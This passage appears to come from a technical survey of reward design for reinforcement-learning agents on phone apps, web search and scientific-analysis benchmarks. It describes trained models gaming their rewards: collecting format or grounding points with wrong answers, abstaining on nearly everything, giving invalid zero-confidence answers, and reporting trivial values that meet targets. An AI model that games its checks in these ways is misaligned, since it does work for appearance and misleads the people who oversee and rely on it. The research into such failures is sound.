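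The restricted reward doesn't have a bad optimum either. An agent that earned the full reward on every task would complete every task, because an attempt had to reach the goal as well as follow the reference. The reward hurt learning because the model often solved tasks in other ways, and those solutions were treated as failures.

### Why builders match a reference

Reference matching is popular because it is easy to set up. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone with no technical training can record a demonstration, and a program can then compare an agent's actions with it. Checking the outcome in a live app requires knowledge of the app's internal logic, and an update to the app can silently break the check. Wang and colleagues add that matching can score every action instead of only the final result, and that it is hard for agents to exploit.

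The main alternative for apps with hidden data is a model that judges screenshots, but it makes mistakes of its own. Wu and colleagues checked by hand 118 attempts on a real phone and found that such a judge had misjudged 12 (10.2%). The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off between rules, which are precise, and language-model judges, which cover a wider range of tasks but can hallucinate.

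*UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used an early reference-matching reward. It added up scores for choosing the right type of action, clicking inside the right box and using the required output format. Training with this reward on only 136 examples improved a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on several tests. Most of the instructions called for a single action, such as clicking the menu icon in the top left corner, so there was usually only one right answer.

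Longer tasks offer more choice of valid actions. To book a flight, a user might press the search button, type a destination or open a list of suggested trips. Im and colleagues had annotators mark every valid action on 4,173 screens and found an average of 2.95 per screen. Scoring agents against a single recorded path understated their success by up to 16.09 percentage points. Developers nevertheless extended the method to longer tasks. *HiconAgent* (2025), for example, rewards a navigation agent for matching the type and value of one annotated action.

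This error makes agents score lower than they should in an evaluation, but their ranking may still be correct if it affects them all about equally. When the score is used as a training reward, the error can train a model to stop doing something that works.

### Eight attempts at deleting an alarm

Wang and colleagues give an example from step 11 of the restricted run, in which the model tried eight times to delete an alarm. In six attempts, it opened the alarm's edit sheet and deleted the alarm there. In another, it followed the reference route, which was to press and hold the alarm to select it. Each of these seven attempts succeeded in three actions, and the eighth failed.

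If any route counts, the rewards are seven 1s and one 0, with a mean of 7/8 = 0.875. The squared distances from the mean add up to

7 × 0.125² + 0.875² = 0.875

Wang and colleagues' figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides this sum by n − 1 = 7 instead of n = 8:

σ = √(0.875 / 7) = 0.354

Each success then has an advantage of 0.125 / 0.354 = +0.354, and the failure has −0.875 / 0.354 = −2.475.

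If only the reference route counts, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is the same, so the signs reverse:

| Attempts | Any route rewarded | Reference route rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Six successes through the edit sheet | +0.354 each | −0.354 each |
| One success by pressing and holding | +0.354 | +2.475 |
| One failure | −2.475 | −0.354 |

Dividing by n, as in the earlier examples, would give 0.378 and 2.646 instead. The signs and the ratio would stay the same.

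The restricted reward penalizes six correct solutions as much as the real failure, and it cuts the penalty on that failure to a seventh. The update made the model's usual way of deleting an alarm less likely, even though that method worked every time.

In other groups, the restricted reward removed the training signal. In a task about the cost of a drive, the six successful attempts tapped a field before typing in it, while the reference had no such tap. None matched the reference, so all eight attempts earned 0 and the group provided no signal. Rewarding any successful route would have given the six successes an advantage of +0.54 each and the two failures −1.62 each. In a weather task, all eight attempts succeeded but none matched the reference. This did no harm, because a group of eight successes provides no signal under either reward.

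Over the whole restricted run, 600 of the 1,536 attempts reached the goal, but only 333 of those also matched the reference. The other 267 (44.5% of the 600) received no reward. In two of the 16 training steps, no group's rewards provided a learning signal.

The drive example also shows that the matching was strict. A grader that ignored an extra tap would have accepted those six attempts, so some of the 10.53-point loss probably comes from how literally the program compared actions rather than from having only one route.

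### Learning from an imperfect reference

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a reference reward can still teach a model a lot. It trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on single steps from recorded demonstrations. For each recorded screen, the model proposed eight actions and earned a reward mainly for matching the recorded one. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live phone tasks, from 13.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 25.2%. A mismatch here affects only one step, whereas in Wang and colleagues' restricted run the agent lost the reward for the whole attempt.

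Yang and colleagues call such a reward partially verifiable because a match shows that an action is valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is wrong. In their experiments, the training reward rose as fast without a KL penalty as with one, but without the penalty, performance on the live phone tasks got worse during training. The final success rate was 21.7% without the penalty, 25.2% with a small one, and 20.0% with one 50 times larger.

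They also tried trusting mismatches less. If p̂ is the share of a group's actions that match the recorded one, their method multiplies every negative advantage by

λ = min(λ₀ + κp̂, 1)

where λ₀ and κ are constants that the developer chooses. With a positive κ, mismatches count for little when few actions in the group match, because many of them may be valid alternatives. They count for more as the model settles on the recorded action. A 4-billion-parameter model's AndroidWorld score rose from 39.1% to 42.6% with this change. That is about four more tasks, and Yang and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to its constants.

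*LiteGUI* (2026) addresses this problem by listing several acceptable actions for each screen and scoring the model against the closest match. On an Ubuntu desktop, for instance, it accepts a menu, a toolbar icon or a keyboard shortcut for creating a folder. Someone still has to list the alternatives, and the model gets no reward for a valid action that isn't on the list.

A developer doesn't need a reference if the simulator exposes its state. Wu and colleagues used the share of goal checks passed, with deductions, as the training reward. An agent that passes three of four checks and wrongly declares the task complete earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. An agent that reaches the goal but keeps acting until time runs out earns half the reward it would otherwise get. For evaluation, they count only complete success. *OpenMobile-2* (2026), which trains on an extended version of MobileGym, also checks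 the final state and allows harmless extra changes.

### Removing features helped on other tasks

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded any route to the goal but removed app features that a task didn't need. For example, an agent learning to set alarms had no stopwatch. They changed 78 of the 192 training templates, all involving the Clock, Notes, Calendar or WeChat apps. Every test still used the complete apps.

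The model trained on the pruned apps completed 56.13% of the test episodes, compared with 51.61% for the model trained on the complete ones. An obvious explanation is that simpler screens made those tasks easier to learn, but the results don't support it:

| Test episodes | Complete apps | Pruned apps |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose training apps were pruned (183) | 97 | 96 |
| Tasks with unchanged training apps (213) | 101 | 128 |
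| Tasks absent from training (69) | 42 | 37 |
| All (465) | 240 | 261 |

The whole gain came from tasks whose apps were identical in both runs. One policy learns all the tasks, so a change to the alarm tasks can affect how it handles a railway app. Wang and colleagues looked for the connection in how their training method turns rewards into updates.

### Long attempts count for more

An attempt consists of several responses, each containing the model's reasoning and one action. The method computes one advantage for the attempt, copies it to every response and then averages over all the responses in the batch. If attempt i has Tᵢ responses and an advantage of Aᵢ, its weight in the update is proportional to

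TᵢAᵢ

A success that takes 12 responses therefore counts four times as much in the update as one that takes three, even though both earn the same reward. With an advantage of +0.354 per response, they contribute about 4.2 and 1.1.

To remove this effect, Wang and colleagues multiplied the advantage of every response by

wᵢ = C / Tᵢ

where C is the average number of responses per attempt. An attempt's total weight is then Tᵢ × (C / Tᵢ) × Aᵢ = CAᵢ, which doesn't depend on its length. If the two successes above were the whole batch, C would be 7.5 and each would contribute about 2.7.

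Wang and colleagues then crossed the two kinds of apps with the two weightings. They took the model from step 12 of the pruned run and trained it for the last four steps in four different ways. For the test, they chose 51 templates that the model had practised before step 12 and that didn't appear in the last four steps. The test therefore measured mainly how well the model kept its skills while it trained on other tasks. The starting model solved 81 of the 153 test episodes. The four continuations solved:

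| Apps in the last four steps | Long attempts weigh more | All attempts weigh the same |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62 | 80 |
| Pruned | 80 | 70 |

With the usual weighting, the model lost 19 successes when it trained on the complete apps and one when it trained on the pruned apps. Equal weighting turned pruning's 18-episode advantage into a 10-episode disadvantage, a change of 28 out of 153 episodes, or 18.3 percentage points. The apps were the same under both weightings, so differences between the apps alone can't explain this change.

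In further runs, giving attempts equal weight only on the 19 pruned templates in these steps raised the complete-app result from 62 to 79 and left the pruned-app result at 80. Doing so only on the other 29 templates gave 64 with complete apps and 71 with pruned apps. So the loss with complete apps came from how the updates weighted long attempts on the tasks that pruning would have simplified.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the long detours that the complete apps allow. An agent may wander through features it doesn't need and still reach the goal, and the update then reinforces that wandering with extra weight. The habit spreads to other apps, where it turns into loops. Of the 24 test episodes that the model stopped solving after training on the complete apps with the usual weighting, 21 ended in loops. On the pruned apps, more of the long attempts failed, so the extra weight discouraged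 wandering.

Overweighted successes don't seem to explain the whole loss. Giving equal weight to successes alone raised the complete-app result only from 62 to 64, and doing the same for failures alone raised it to 66. Only changing both together brought it back to around 80. The experiment is stronger evidence that length weighting caused the loss than that successful detours did.

Equal weighting isn't a general remedy either, since it made the pruned-app result worse. Removing features and changing the weights both change which attempts dominate an update, and the better choice for one depends on the other.

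### Removing records hurt

The contents of the environment mattered too. In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues left the reward and the features alone and removed records that a task didn't need, such as unrelated alarms or messages. They changed 78 templates and kept at most zero, one or two unrelated records in each list. Final success in the complete apps was lower in all three cases:

| Unrelated records kept per list | Success after 8 steps | Success after 16 steps | Final change from complete apps |
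|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.44% | 51.61% | |
| Up to two | 48.82% | 49.68% | −1.93 points |
| Up to one | 46.88% | 47.31% | −4.30 points |
| None | 45.59% | 47.96% | −3.66 points |

Halfway through training, all three versions were ahead, so shorter lists seemed to speed up early learning. By the end, they had fallen behind on the kinds of task they had practised and were about level on new ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model not having seen full lists before the test. Changing the reward would not give a model practice at finding one alarm among many if its training apps never contained many.

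Instability may also have contributed. In the run that kept up to one unrelated record, output-format errors rose from 12 to 175 between steps 8 and 16, and a model that produces malformed output will do badly regardless of how long the lists are.

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues built MobileGym-Lite, which rewards any route and keeps every record but removes some unneeded features from 72 templates. It prunes less than the earlier version. For example, alarm tasks keep the world clock. The model trained on MobileGym-Lite completed 55.48% of the test episodes, 3.87 points more than the model trained on the complete apps. Its training run also limited the size of policy changes more tightly after step 8. Without the tighter limit, it scored 53.76%, so pruning alone accounted for only about half of the lead. The tighter limit didn't help the model trained on the complete apps, which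 solved 238 episodes with it and 240 without it.

Builders save a modest amount of work. The app code that a pruned task needs shrank by 14.05% on average. A coding agent used about 33% fewer tokens to rebuild ten of the apps with only the features that the main tasks use than to build them in full.

*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generates small web versions of real apps and uses program checks as the reward. Its agents did 3.27% better on real tasks than agents trained in the real apps. The two groups also had different rewards, because the only reward available in the real apps was noisy judgements based on screenshots.

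### Seeds, model size and real phones

Wang and colleagues report training and evaluating with three random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.02 points for the complete apps and 0.96 for MobileGym-Lite, both small compared with the gap between them. But the 1,536 attempts they count for the restricted run correspond to a single pass through training, so the seeds may have changed only the details of the test tasks. If so, these figures leave out the variation between training runs. The paper reports no spread for the restricted reward or for the record experiments.

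The four-way experiment hints at how large that variation might be. One of its continuations, with pruned apps and the usual weighting, appears to repeat the last four steps of the original pruned run. The original run went from 224 successes to 261 in those steps, while the repeat reached only 234. That 27-episode difference is larger than the 21-episode gain from pruning and each of the losses from removing records (9 to 20 episodes), but well below the 49-episode loss from the restricted reward.

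The length-weighting result is better supported than this comparison suggests. Across the four continuations and the eight runs with partly equal weights, every score fell into one of three ranges (62–66, 70–71 or 79–81), depending on which tasks had equal weights. Random variation of 20 or more episodes would have obscured that pattern. Some unreported difference in set-up may therefore explain why the repeat fell short of the original.

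All of these runs used one 4-billion-parameter model in one simulator, and Wang and colleagues name other starting models and simulators as the next step. A stronger model might lose less because it uses the reference route more often, or lose more because it knows more alternatives. But whatever the model's size, an unrewarded success gets a negative advantage whenever its group also contains a rewarded one, as in the alarm group.

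Some evidence suggests that skills learned in MobileGym carry over to real phones. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model with their partial-credit reward and tested it on a Redmi phone. Its success rate on 59 tasks rose from 32.2% to 72.9%, close to the simulator's 33.9% to 76.7%. They chose these tasks because the model could solve them at least some of the time in simulation, and they chose many of them because training had helped. On their full set of 256 simulated tasks, the success rate rose only from 9.4% to 22.2%. Nobody has yet tested the restricted reward or the pruned apps on a real phone.

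## Search agents: format points, cost penalties and guessing

The phone agent's restricted reward treated many successes as failures, whereas rewards for search agents often give points to failed attempts. A search agent answers a question by repeatedly sending queries to a search engine and reading the results. Correct answers are rare on hard questions, so trainers often add points for tidy formatting, using evidence or making few searches. An agent can earn many of these points with a wrong answer. Even a reward for correct answers alone encourages guessing, because it makes a guess worth more than admitting ignorance.

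### Three ways to score an answer

Exact match gives 1 if the agent's answer is the same as the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

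Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie". Exact match gives 0, but precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. F1 can also give wrong answers substantial credit. If the reference is "12 May 1936" and the agent answers "12 May 1963", F1 is 0.67. A language-model judge should accept the first answer and reject the second, although a policy can learn to write answers that one particular judge scores highly.

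Teams often train with one of these scores and evaluate with another. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a character-level F1 score as the training reward, then uses GPT-4 to judge the trained agent's answers.

### Format points

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, trained an agent to answer hard medical questions in Chinese, which took about 27 tool calls on average. They started from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search model with 30 billion parameters, and used supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO with groups of eight. They tried two rewards. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the attempt follows the required format and 0 otherwise. The first reward adds format points to correctness:

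R = C + wF

Lin and colleagues don't give the weight w, but they say format can make up only a small fraction of the total and still cause trouble. In the second reward, format counts only if the answer is correct:

R = C × (0.8 + 0.2F)

A correct answer earns 1 with good formatting and 0.8 without it, and a wrong answer earns 0 either way. With the first reward, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend, but with the second, both rose.

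The group-relative advantage suggests why a small weight did so much damage. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, four of them are well formatted, and w is 0.1:

| Attempts | Advantage when format points are added | Advantage when format needs a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four wrong, well formatted | +1 | 0 |
| Four wrong, badly formatted | −1 | 0 |

The additive reward reinforces four wrong answers as strongly as if they were correct. Reducing w to 0.001 would change nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. The problem mostly disappears when a group contains a correct answer. If one of the four well-formatted attempts were right, it would earn 1.1, and the other three would fall below the group's mean of 0.175.

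Format points also encouraged guessing. Lin and colleagues observed that models learned to give an answer before the context window filled up, even if it was wrong, because the right format earned points.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the gated reward provides no training signal, just as the regression gate in coding provides none when every attempt breaks something. Lin and colleagues reduced this loss of signal by removing questions that were too hard or too easy. When every answer is correct, formatting can still dominate an update, as code layout did in the OpenEnv example, but a wrong answer cannot gain from its formatting.

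The evidence for the gate is a pair of training curves, with no benchmark scores for the additive version. Reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised the agent's score on the team's own 140-question benchmark from 52.2% to 55.7%, or about five questions. Supervised fine-tuning had already added 11.5 points. The agent also made fewer tool calls, although the reward did not penalize them. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard web-search questions in Chinese, its correct answers took 24.0 calls on average, down from 28.1.

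### Grounding, cost and redundancy

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a search agent with a more elaborate reward. The agent has 4 billion parameters and answers general-knowledge questions from a Wikipedia index. When it was trained only on correctness, its performance levelled off below that of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters.

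Part of the cause was the environment, which gave the agent too few turns to finish questions that need two or three searches. Changing the reward couldn't have fixed this, but raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on these questions by about 15 points.

Verma then tried to teach better search habits with a sum of five components. If f is the F1 score of the answer, the reward was

R = f + A

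A = w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages, cost is the number of searches, and redundancy measures how similar the queries are to each other. The last component penalises malformed tool calls.

At step 500, the agent's exact-match score averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the agent's outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. (The book also dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but its own figures show it earlier.)

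Verma's explanation is that the agent earned points for each component separately, so it could collect the easy points and neglect the hard component. The figures for step 1,000 suggest that the agent searched little, although the text describes it as searching a lot. It made about one query per question and had a grounding score of about 88%. A single search avoids the redundancy penalty and most of the cost penalty, and copying a phrase from the retrieved passage earns grounding points whether or not the phrase answers the question.

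An example with invented weights shows how this can happen. Let grounding be worth up to 0.5 and each search cost 0.1:

| | F1 | Grounding | Searches | Sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly right answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Wrong answer copied from a passage | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |

The sum ranks the wrong answer higher. The last column uses the reward that replaced it, in which the other components count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

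R = f + g(f) × A, where g(f) = f / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

The gate g is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Because g increases gradually with F1, an almost correct answer still receives some reward for good search behavior.

This gate has weaknesses. It removes penalties as well as bonuses from wrong answers, so an agent can make any number of useless searches before a wrong answer without lowering its reward. If the penalties on a fully correct answer add up to more than 1/0.73, or 1.37, that answer earns less than a wrong one. Because the gate depends on F1, the wrong date in the earlier example would open it to 0.44. Verma warns that on a task where F1 is nearly always 0, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing.

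Verma tested the design by removing parts of it. With F1 alone, the agent made needless searches and the run collapsed, so the extra components helped. With all five components but no gate, the run did not collapse but performed worse. Among the versions that changed the reward's structure, the one with a constant gate weight performed worst. The tests of individual components are incomplete. The run without the grounding component ran out of memory, Verma paused the one without the cost component, and the one without the redundancy component had not started.

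The final agent's performance is harder to judge. In the main comparison, it beat the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 on two of six benchmarks, but its average exact-match score was lower, at 28.2% against 33.9%. Verma credits the wins to the gated reward. However, the agent's scores on two of the benchmarks, 61.1% and 33.3%, are identical to those reported in the book for an earlier run that changed the search tool's description, so the gate may not explain the wins. A later version scored 66.7% on one benchmark with about 36 test questions and 55.6% with 500. Its overall average was 30.8% in one 500-question test and 23.1% in another, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy.

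### Components that level off at different speeds

Adding reward components together doesn't always derail training. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to review machine-learning papers with a tool that searches for earlier work. The reward was a plain sum, with no gate, of scores for format, tool use, citations and similarity to a human review of the same paper. The table gives average scores before and after training. The similarity scores come from applying the reward formula to the reported raw scores.

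| Component | Before | After | When most of the gain came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required sections and length | 1.49 | 1.50 | First 100 steps |
| Number of searches | 0.76 | 1.00 | First 100 steps |
| Consistent citations | −0.93 | 0.79 | First 100 steps |
| References found by the search tool | −0.82 | 0.86 | Throughout training |
| Similarity to a human review | −0.46 | −0.18 | Throughout training |
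| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 | |

Once every attempt in a group earns full marks for format, that component no longer affects the advantages. The easy components therefore stopped affecting most updates early on, and the model learned mainly from the harder ones. This may explain why the sum worked better here than in QuarkMedSearch. The model already earned almost full marks for format, and the similarity score usually differs between attempts, so formatting alone rarely determines a group's advantages. Su and colleagues didn't test a gated version.

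The total still exaggerates how much the reviews improved. Only one component, similarity to a human review, concerns the substance of the criticism, and it accounts for 7% of the total gain. People preferred the model's reviews to human ones 80% of the time before training and 85% after. Every preference rate in the study is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per model, so the improvement may come from a single comparison.

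The search component gave +1 for one or two rounds of searching, −1 for none and −0.6 for anything else. GPT-5.2 averaged −0.55, mainly because it ran more than two rounds, yet people preferred its reviews to human ones 90% of the time, the highest rate of any model.

### Why guessing pays

Removing every extra component leaves a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose that after searching, the agent has a probability p of being right. An answer earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so the agent never loses by guessing. If each wrong answer instead costs c points, answering pays only when

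p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the agent should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. An agent that is 60% sure gains an average of 0.2 points by answering when c = 1 (0.6 − 0.4), but loses an average of 0.6 points when c = 3 (0.6 − 3 × 0.4).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that evaluations keep this incentive to guess in place. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Search doesn't remove the problem, because a guess can still earn points when the search fails.

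They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, which is the same rule solved for the penalty. They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3. Without a stated target, models that differ in caution do best under different penalties, so no imperfect model is best for everyone.

Liu and colleagues found the expected pattern when they compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version that another team had trained to search, using a reward for correct answers. Both had instructions to indicate when they couldn't solve a question. On 80 questions, the trained version gave more correct answers than the original (51% against 41%) but also more wrong ones (45% against 40%). It answered "I don't know" to 4% of questions, compared with 19% for the original.

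### Rewarding "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so c = 1. They compared this with a binary reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and errors. The table shows average results on four question sets when the models had retrieved documents to work from, in per cent:

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
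|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered the Llama model's share of correct answers by 7.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 0.27 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For the Qwen model, the threshold is 0.29. Wei and colleagues' main metric is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average training reward, so it favours their method.

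The group-relative advantage applies the 50% threshold without an estimate of the agent's confidence. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, two abstain and four are wrong. The mean reward is −0.25, and the advantages are +1.51 for correct answers, +0.30 for abstentions and −0.90 for errors. Training makes abstention more likely here because wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If correct answers outnumbered wrong ones, abstentions would fall below the mean.

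Penalizing wrong answers is equivalent to giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, then adding c to each reward and dividing by 1 + c gives 1, c/(1 + c) and 0, without changing GRPO's advantages. Wei and colleagues' reward, where c = 1, is therefore equivalent to giving an abstention half the credit of a correct answer.

### The abstention trap

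If an agent gets a fixed reward for abstaining, it may stop trying before it has learned to search. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent on questions that require several facts. It reached 49.3% accuracy without a reward for abstaining, but with a reward of only 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

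An abstention reward of 0.05 still favours answering whenever the agent has more than a 5% chance of being right, and the run without that reward shows that the agent could have learned to answer about half the questions. The problem instead arose early in training, when many groups contain no correct answer. If one of eight attempts abstains and the rest are wrong, standard-deviation scaling gives the abstention the same advantage as a lone correct answer would get, even though the abstention earns only 0.05.

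*KARL* (2026) reports the same "abstention trap" with fixed three-way rewards in question answering without a search agent. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate the early updates that affect abstention. Once every attempt in a group abstains, the group provides no training signal to move the policy back toward answering.

The starting policy matters more than the size of the reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment after fine-tuning the model on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching successfully. Even with a reward of 0.2, the model then abstained on only 23.9% of questions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an abstention the same reward as a correct answer, which makes it optimal to abstain whenever the answer isn't certain. The trained model still answered almost half of the questions in one set and nearly three quarters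 in another. The paper attributes this to training that changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

The effect of mixing unanswerable questions into the training data is no more predictable. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, Zhang and colleagues' model abstained on 52.2% of test questions if it started untrained and on 1.8% if it started from the fine-tuned version.

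### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to pay more for abstaining on questions the agent is likely to get wrong. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention solves each question. If that rate is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the model almost never solves and 0.13 on one it solves half the time. If the measured rate is still accurate, answering pays when p is above about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the whole batch abstains more than expected and raises it when the batch abstains less.

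The results below are percentages for the fine-tuned starting model, averaged over three question sets. The last column is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the score when c = 1.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 | 11.6 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 | 21.5 |
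| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 14.1 | 29.7 |
| Per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| Per question, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 | 29.9 |

When both rewards led to about 28% wrong answers, the per-question reward gave 4.1 points more correct answers than the fixed one, so it seems to have taught the model to judge better when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it scores highest on their metric, the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct). If the scoring penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one, γ = 1 is better and the best fixed reward does almost as well, so the method's measured benefit depends on how heavily errors are penalised.

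Liu and colleagues' BAPO instead restricts when abstention earns anything. An abstention earns 0.5 only if no attempt in the group is correct. The bonus is normally off early in training, until accuracy on a validation set stops rising, and comes on during this period only if fewer than 5% of responses abstain. Later, it is off for questions on which the agent is still producing many different answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages on four benchmarks were:

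| Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 45.1 | 0 | 54.9 |
| BAPO | 44.8 | 16.8 | 38.4 |
| Always 0.5 for abstaining | 30.6 | 53.1 | 16.3 |

BAPO cut wrong answers by 16.5 points and lost almost no correct ones, but some of its abstentions were unnecessary. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the correctness-only agent could answer about 23% of the questions on which BAPO abstained.

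Liu and colleagues say the fixed bonus caused reward hacking. The agent became worse at finding answers, but its behaviour suited the reward. With half a point for each abstention, it averages 0.57 points per question, compared with 0.53 for the BAPO agent. Someone who prefers the BAPO agent's behaviour must think a wrong answer is less than about 0.64 times as bad as a correct answer is good. In a medical setting, the more cautious agent might be better.

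*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) suggests setting the abstention reward to the value of whatever happens after the agent abstains, such as passing the question to someone else. If a human expert would take over and the result would be worth 0.7 of an immediate correct answer, the reward for abstaining should be 0.7. This defines the behavior to aim for, but an untrained agent may still fall into the abstention trap before learning it.

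### Asking for a confidence score

Instead of fixing a threshold in training, a developer can have the model state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) calls its version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. With C again equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

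R = C − (q − C)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model earns more by finding better answers as well as by reporting its confidence accurately. A user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses c from a wrong one can then ignore any answer with q below c/(1 + c).

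Other ways of rewarding honest confidence can destroy accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also tried a logarithmic score, which adds ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. Under this rule, an honest model with a 34% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.34 + 0.34 ln 0.34 + 0.66 ln 0.66, or about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest attempt earns more on average than a deliberate error only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

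In a small test where the model had to predict the next choice in a sequence, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. This produced a perfect calibration score and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4% and the average calibration error was 0.02.

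## Scientific analysis and program speed: continuous scores as rewards

Benchmarks for scientific analysis and program speed often produce continuous scores, because a river-flow forecast can be off by any amount and a program can be sped up by any factor, whereas a search agent's answer is usually right or wrong. With continuous scores as rewards, attempts in a group rarely all receive the same reward, so groups that provide no training signal are less common. But the size of a difference in score also affects the update, and that size may reflect the units, the task or noise in the timing measurements more than the quality of the work.

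### ST-Bench: a score unsuited to training

*ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether teams of language-model agents analyse scientific data better than a single agent. Most of its 100 tasks come from published studies of rivers, crops and methane from wetlands. An agent might have to cluster river basins, for example, and many clusterings can be valid. Each task therefore lists metrics, most with a target, such as a cluster-separation score above 0.3.

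For evaluation, a filter first discards unrealistic outputs. An output must contain finite numbers, at least one of them positive, and must not contain −1, which programs often return when something fails. The score for a task is the success rate over realistic outputs multiplied by the average share of targets they meet.

Cheng and colleagues call this score "unsuitable as a training reward" because outputs consisting only of 0 or −1 trivially meet several targets, so an optimiser would converge on them. For example, both 0 and −1 pass if the target is an error below 0.5.

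The filter already rejects those outputs, though, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict. The objection makes sense for the target checks without the filter. A weaker version still holds with the filter, because the filter applies to the output as a whole. A single genuine positive number, such as the count of clusters, would let a fake error of 0 through.

The replacement reward for each metric is

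s = 0.10 × valid + 0.40 × target + 0.50 × reference

Here "valid" is 1 for any finite number, and "target" is 1 if the value meets the target. "Reference" measures, from 0 to 1, how close the value is to one that a single agent produced earlier. The whole metric scores 0 if the agent reports 0 and the reference isn't 0. The reward for a query is the average over its metrics.

Suppose the metric is an error, the target is below 0.5 and the single agent's error was 0.4. If "reference" is the single agent's error divided by the new one, the rewards are:

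| Reported error | Valid | Target | Reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0 | | | | 0 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

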